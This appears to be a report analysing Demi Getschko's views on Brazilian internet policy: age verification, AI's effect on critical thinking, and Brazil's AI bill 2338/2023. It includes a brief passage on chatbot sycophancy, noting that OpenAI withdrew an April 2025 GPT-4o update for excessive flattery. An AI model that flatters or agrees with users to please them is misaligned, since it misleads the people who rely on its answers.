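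His own brief comment on the principles appears in an editorial he signed in January 2026 as editor-in-chief of *Revista .br*. In it, he offers them as a guide for any future regulation and acknowledges that much of the population wants more transparency and effective ways to hold platforms responsible. He does not take a position there on individual principles.

### Age checks

Getschko was far more outspoken about children's access to the internet at the IEA seminar on 13 November 2025, where he described a recent meeting on online child protection at Fiesp, São Paulo's industry federation. He had told the meeting that the internet contains all kinds of things, and that people need to control their own side of it because they cannot know what a site in Turkey or Azerbaijan will do. Representatives of Meta and YouTube then said that children were safe on their services, because Meta examined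 a child's profile and contacts and YouTube had a channel where everything was suitable. When asked for his final opinion, Getschko ironically proposed giving up on the internet and keeping only Meta and YouTube. He said that some people had taken him literally.

He worried that requiring every site to check visitors' ages would give more power to the large companies the rule was meant to restrain. Large platforms could do this easily because they already know a great deal about their users, but a small site that collects no personal data could not. The law would therefore shut people out of the sites that respect their privacy. He imagined losing access to the Vatican Library because it does not ask his age and might have a nude statue.

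He also compared a child going online to a child entering a forest, which has both birds and wolves. He said nobody expects the forest to become careful when a child walks in, so the care has to come from the child's side. He takes similar care himself, having refused to register his biometric data at NIC.br, where he still enters the building with a badge. This is consistent with his support for displaying the names of people who register domains, because they are publishing, whereas age checks would identify people who only want to read.

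Supporters of Brazil's 2025 law protecting children online had strong reasons for wanting it. Congress passed it in August, weeks after the YouTuber Felca published a widely watched video about adults who profit from sexualised images of children. Brant cites the need to protect children and the amount of crime online, which he blames on the absence of regulation. Campagnucci wants rules that prevent harm across a whole system instead of punishing individuals afterwards. The forest comparison does not address these concerns, because recommendation systems, unlike a forest, tailor what each child encounters, and parents cannot see most of this happening.

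Getschko's argument about cost is stronger, but the law is narrower than the rule he attacked. It requires effective age checks for content unsuitable for minors and does not make every website identify its visitors, so the Vatican Library would probably be unaffected. CGI.br's principle of proportionate regulation could also protect small sites, if lawmakers tied the heaviest duties to a service's size and the risks it creates. Alternatively, the phone could check the user's age once and send each site only confirmation of whether the person is an adult. That would spare small sites the expense, but it would make everyone else depend on Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly all phones, for another service.

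Getschko would prefer to use antitrust law against the large companies, and called it a very reasonable form of control. He also blamed users for choosing comfort and helping to concentrate the network. Antitrust cases could reduce the companies' power without requiring readers to identify themselves, but they take years, and breaking up a platform would not alone make its content safer for children.

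## What he has said about artificial intelligence

Getschko made his fullest public comments on artificial intelligence in a few minutes of his talk on 13 November 2025, in which he also criticised age checks. The seminar was about journalism, and he told the audience that he was not competent to say how public debate would evolve and would keep to generalities about the internet. His comments on AI in the IEA proceedings are therefore anecdotes and worries rather than a worked-out theory.

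### The slide rule

His main example dates from 1971, his first year studying engineering. Oswaldo Fontes Torres, who taught the introductory course, warned the students that calculators were making people lose their sense of the size of things.

Until then, engineers had multiplied with a slide rule, a ruler with a sliding strip, both marked with logarithmic scales. Moving the strip adds two lengths, and because the lengths are logarithms, their sum marks the product of the two numbers. The scales run only from 1 to 10, so the rule gives the digits of the answer but not the position of the decimal point. For example, 4 × 4 and 40 × 400 both come out as 1.6.

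The user had to supply the rest. In Getschko's example the cursor stops at 1.6. If the engineer is calculating a person's height, the answer must be 1.6 metres. For a beam it is perhaps 16 centimetres, and for a road 16 kilometres. Nobody would write down a man 1.6 millimetres tall, because the method worked only for people who already had a rough idea of the answer. (He also offered a bacterium of 0.6 millimetres, which is hundreds of times too big for nearly all bacteria and rather proves the professor's point.)

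Getschko thinks AI worsens a problem that already exists with calculators. A user who sees 1,600 on a calculator accepts it, even though the true answer may be 1.6 or 16, because nothing has forced them to estimate the answer first. With AI, he said, people enter into a kind of symbiosis with the program and may gradually stop criticising what it gives them.

The comparison is stronger than he made it. A calculator returns the right number if the user presses the right keys, so the old mental estimate mostly caught the user's own mistakes. A chatbot can give a fluent, false answer even to a clear question. Text also has no decimal point to check. An engineer can learn how thick beams usually are, but someone asking about an unfamiliar illness often has no rough answer in mind to compare with the chatbot's.

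Calculators did not ruin engineering, and people have complained about much older tools. Getschko himself mentioned that Socrates and Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, but he did not say whether they were right. He also cited research suggesting that human IQ had fallen, but he said he did not know how reliable it was and offered nothing to link such a fall to AI.

André Stangl, a philosopher at the Federal University of Bahia, had spoken just before Getschko and described his own use of AI as "cognitive symbiosis", which he meant as praise. Stangl has a neurodivergence that makes handwriting difficult, and said he finished his degree only thanks to computers. Both men pay for ChatGPT. A fair account of the technology has to include both the ability Getschko worries users may lose and the one Stangl has gained.

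### Whether ChatGPT ever disagrees

Getschko also claimed that these programs generally produce something in line with the user's thinking and will "never" produce anything contrary to it. As evidence, he said he had asked ChatGPT to turn a text he had recently written into a newspaper sketch in the style of João do Rio, who chronicled Rio de Janeiro in the early twentieth century. He thought the result was much better than his own version. When he showed the program his version, it advised him not to use it because it lacked the flavour of the other.

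The story is an odd example of a program that never contradicts anyone, since ChatGPT told him his writing was worse. A more defensible claim is that ChatGPT works within the user's aim. It criticised his imitation of João do Rio, but nothing in his story suggests that it questioned whether he should be imitating the writer at all.

Excessive agreement with users, which researchers call "sycophancy", is a real problem. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the program too flattering. The episode supports Getschko's worry, but his "never" is too strong, because OpenAI treated the flattery as a fault and a user who asks a chatbot for the best objections to a plan will usually get some. People who do not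 think to ask are in greater danger. Anecdotes like his cannot show how often current models give in to a user who is wrong.

He had made a similar point about social media four years earlier. In the 2021 interview with Santaella, he warned readers not to assume that articles were true just because they matched the reader's opinions and had arrived in an "automatic and mysterious" way. This warning is better than his claim about ChatGPT because it holds even if ChatGPT sometimes disagrees with its users.

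### The email to Steve

An exchange with ChatGPT alarmed him more. He had to tell Steve Crocker, the American engineer who wrote the first of the internet's technical memos in 1969, about CGI.br's thirtieth anniversary. He drafted an email in English beginning "Dear Steve" and asked ChatGPT to polish it. It suggested a comma, then added that he should be more formal if this Steve was Steve Crocker. Getschko called this worrying, even terrifying, because the program seemed to know what he wanted to say before he had said it.

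ChatGPT could have identified Crocker from the draft alone, since few people called Steve are likely to be invited to an internet anniversary in Brazil and Crocker is prominent in published histories of the network. It could also have used information about Getschko stored from earlier conversations, as Stangl had just pointed out that the paid version builds up a history with its user. Getschko did not say which he suspected.

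Getschko's own test for privacy is that information should stay in the setting where someone gave it. In an interview with the cultural organisation Sesc São Paulo (2018), he said that a head waiter may reasonably ask a regular customer about the usual drink, but the taxi driver who took the customer there has no need to know it. By that test, ChatGPT did nothing wrong by using an email to improve the same email, though it would have if it had passed the information to an advertiser. The story is good evidence of how much a program can infer, but weak evidence that ChatGPT invaded his privacy.

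### Search engines that answer

Getschko also described how searching had changed. Users once had to know where to find each thing. Yahoo came next, followed by automatic search engines. Now, he said, people no longer visit the sites, because the search engine has already visited them and gives the answer. He said this was certainly comfortable, but would not say whether it was good or bad.

*IA pode colocar em risco a própria internet que a criou* (Coelho, 2026) argues that AI answers are reducing visits to websites and threatening the diversity of sources. If that continues, publishers will have less reason to produce the pages that the answers depend on.

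Getschko's usual principles offer little protection against this, since nobody has broken net neutrality and the problem lies in a service built on top of the internet. The remaining protections are antitrust law and the users themselves, whose preference for comfort he partly blamed for the network's concentration. He therefore considered education and critical thinking essential.

He is right that nobody forced people to prefer a single page with their friends, their news and an AI already built in. But blaming them does not get the sites their visitors back, since a site needs thousands of visitors and a careful reader who clicks through to the original article is only one. He was more practical in the discussion afterwards, when he agreed "100%" with a questioner who suggested refusing to register one's face at building entrances, so as not to feed the databases used to train neural networks.

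### Earlier statements

Some of these worries go back to concerns Getschko raised in the 2018 interview, which does not discuss AI by name. He described a refrigerator that orders more beer when the owner takes the last one. A bathroom scale might send a record of the owner's weight gain to a doctor, who might then stop the refrigerator from placing the order. He accepted that such a house would be convenient, but asked how anyone would stop the devices from extracting data about the people living in it. He thought any store of personal data would eventually leak.

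In the same interview he said that more advanced tools are simpler to use; a mobile phone, for example, is easier to use than a typewriter was. He also thought that reading on phones was making people more superficial. His argument about calculators and AI connects these two observations, since an easy tool lets the user stop thinking.

By 2021 he had told Santaella that he wanted his column in the newspaper O Estado de S. Paulo to focus on AI and connected devices. He expected them to bring progress and comfort, but also security risks and changes in social behaviour. Searches for his columns on AI found none by title, so this report uses the 2025 talk as the main statement of his views.

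In that interview, Santaella asked how to avoid the side effects of a rush to regulate social networks, which she said was also imposing hasty limits on AI, often without knowledge of the subject. Getschko answered with his argument against spying on everyone to prevent wrongdoing. He did not mention AI, so the exchange does not show that he opposes regulating it.

### Brazil's AI bill

Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced bill 2338/2023, Brazil's main proposal for a general law on AI, and the Senate approved it on 10 December 2024. According to Vilela, the Senate's text divides AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans those with excessive risk, such as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and systems that predict crimes. High-risk systems, in areas such as health and security, must meet strict requirements for transparency, safety and human supervision. The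 national data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate enforcement with other executive bodies.

The risk level depends on the use as well as the technology. Brasil de Fato (2024) gives the example of facial recognition, which may be low-risk when used to unlock a phone and high-risk when used to monitor crowds in public. Paula Guedes, of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told the newspaper that the bill guaranteed a minimum of safety and that the Chamber of Deputies should still add to it. She was particularly concerned about artists losing work to systems built on human work.

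The Chamber has been slow to act on the bill, which it received on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote until he had talked to the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still drafting his report on the bill (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*). A month later, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the elections. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

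There is no known statement by Getschko on the bill or on severe risks from AI, and he did not mention an AI regulator in the talk or in his 2018 and 2021 interviews. In the seminar's discussion, Santaella said that environmental damage was a more likely cause of human extinction than AI, but Getschko did not discuss the subject.

No CGI.br position on the bill turned up either, although the committee comments on so much internet legislation that it may well have one. Its coordinator, Renata Mielli, told the seminar that regulation was "urgent and necessary", though not enough by itself. She agreed with Getschko about critical thinking but wanted people to question how companies design these systems as well as how they themselves use them. She was speaking from the floor and did not present this as the committee's view. In September 2026 CGI.br published a new edition of its guide to the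 internet and elections that emphasizes the risks of generative AI, according to Folha Democrata's *CGIbr lança segunda edição do Guia Internet, Democracia e Eleições*. This warning does not amount to support for a particular bill. Even a formal committee position would not be evidence of what Getschko himself thinks.

His general views do not show whether he supports the AI bill. He distrusts hasty laws, and told Santaella with approval that the Marco Civil had taken more than six years of public debate. The AI bill has taken about half that time, so it has hardly been rushed. His slide-rule argument also applies to a weakness in the bill's requirement for human supervision, because a supervisor with no independent idea of the right answer will approve whatever the system produces. That is a reason to train supervisors well, which Getschko could accept whether or not he supported the bill.

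### Almeida's case for control

Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, had argued for doing more earlier in the same session. He thought Brazil could either stay passive and leave AI to four or five American companies and one or two Chinese ones, or try to exert some control. He did not think either option was ideal.

Getschko said that regulating Facebook would have been much easier around 2012 or 2013, before its economic and political interests were so entrenched, but that nobody then could have imagined its role in elections. He said governments face the same problem with AI, whose effects are largely unpredictable. He added that Brazil lacks specialised workers and computing infrastructure, and that it took a court decision and heavy political pressure to make X, formerly Twitter, obey Brazilian law.

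Almeida therefore proposed provisional rules that the authorities would keep adjusting. His example was the 2024 municipal elections, when the Superior Electoral Court set rules for AI in campaign advertising and the platforms complied. According to Startupi, the court imposed strict requirements again for the 2026 elections while Congress was postponing its own law.

He also rejected a single regulator. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics for her work on shared resources, he imagined several decision-making bodies, with one like CGI.br working alongside agencies for particular sectors. Getschko has spent thirty years on such a body and would probably not object to the model. Both men think power is too concentrated.

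Getschko and Almeida differ over which mistake is worse. Getschko fears rules that favour the largest companies, as in his objection to age checks. Almeida's provisional rules would make a bad decision easier to reverse, but constant revision would be hardest on small organisations without lawyers. Almeida answers the related complaint that regulation stifles innovation with the examples of aviation and medicines, two heavily regulated industries that have kept innovating. Very large companies operate in both industries, so the examples do not answer Getschko's objection.

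Almeida's better argument concerns people who never chose to use AI. He described a doctoral thesis on algorithms in the justice system, which showed that different language models could lead to different results. A careful ChatGPT user can compare two answers and recover some of the check that the slide rule imposed, but a defendant whose judge relies on a single model cannot, even if the defendant is a critical reader.
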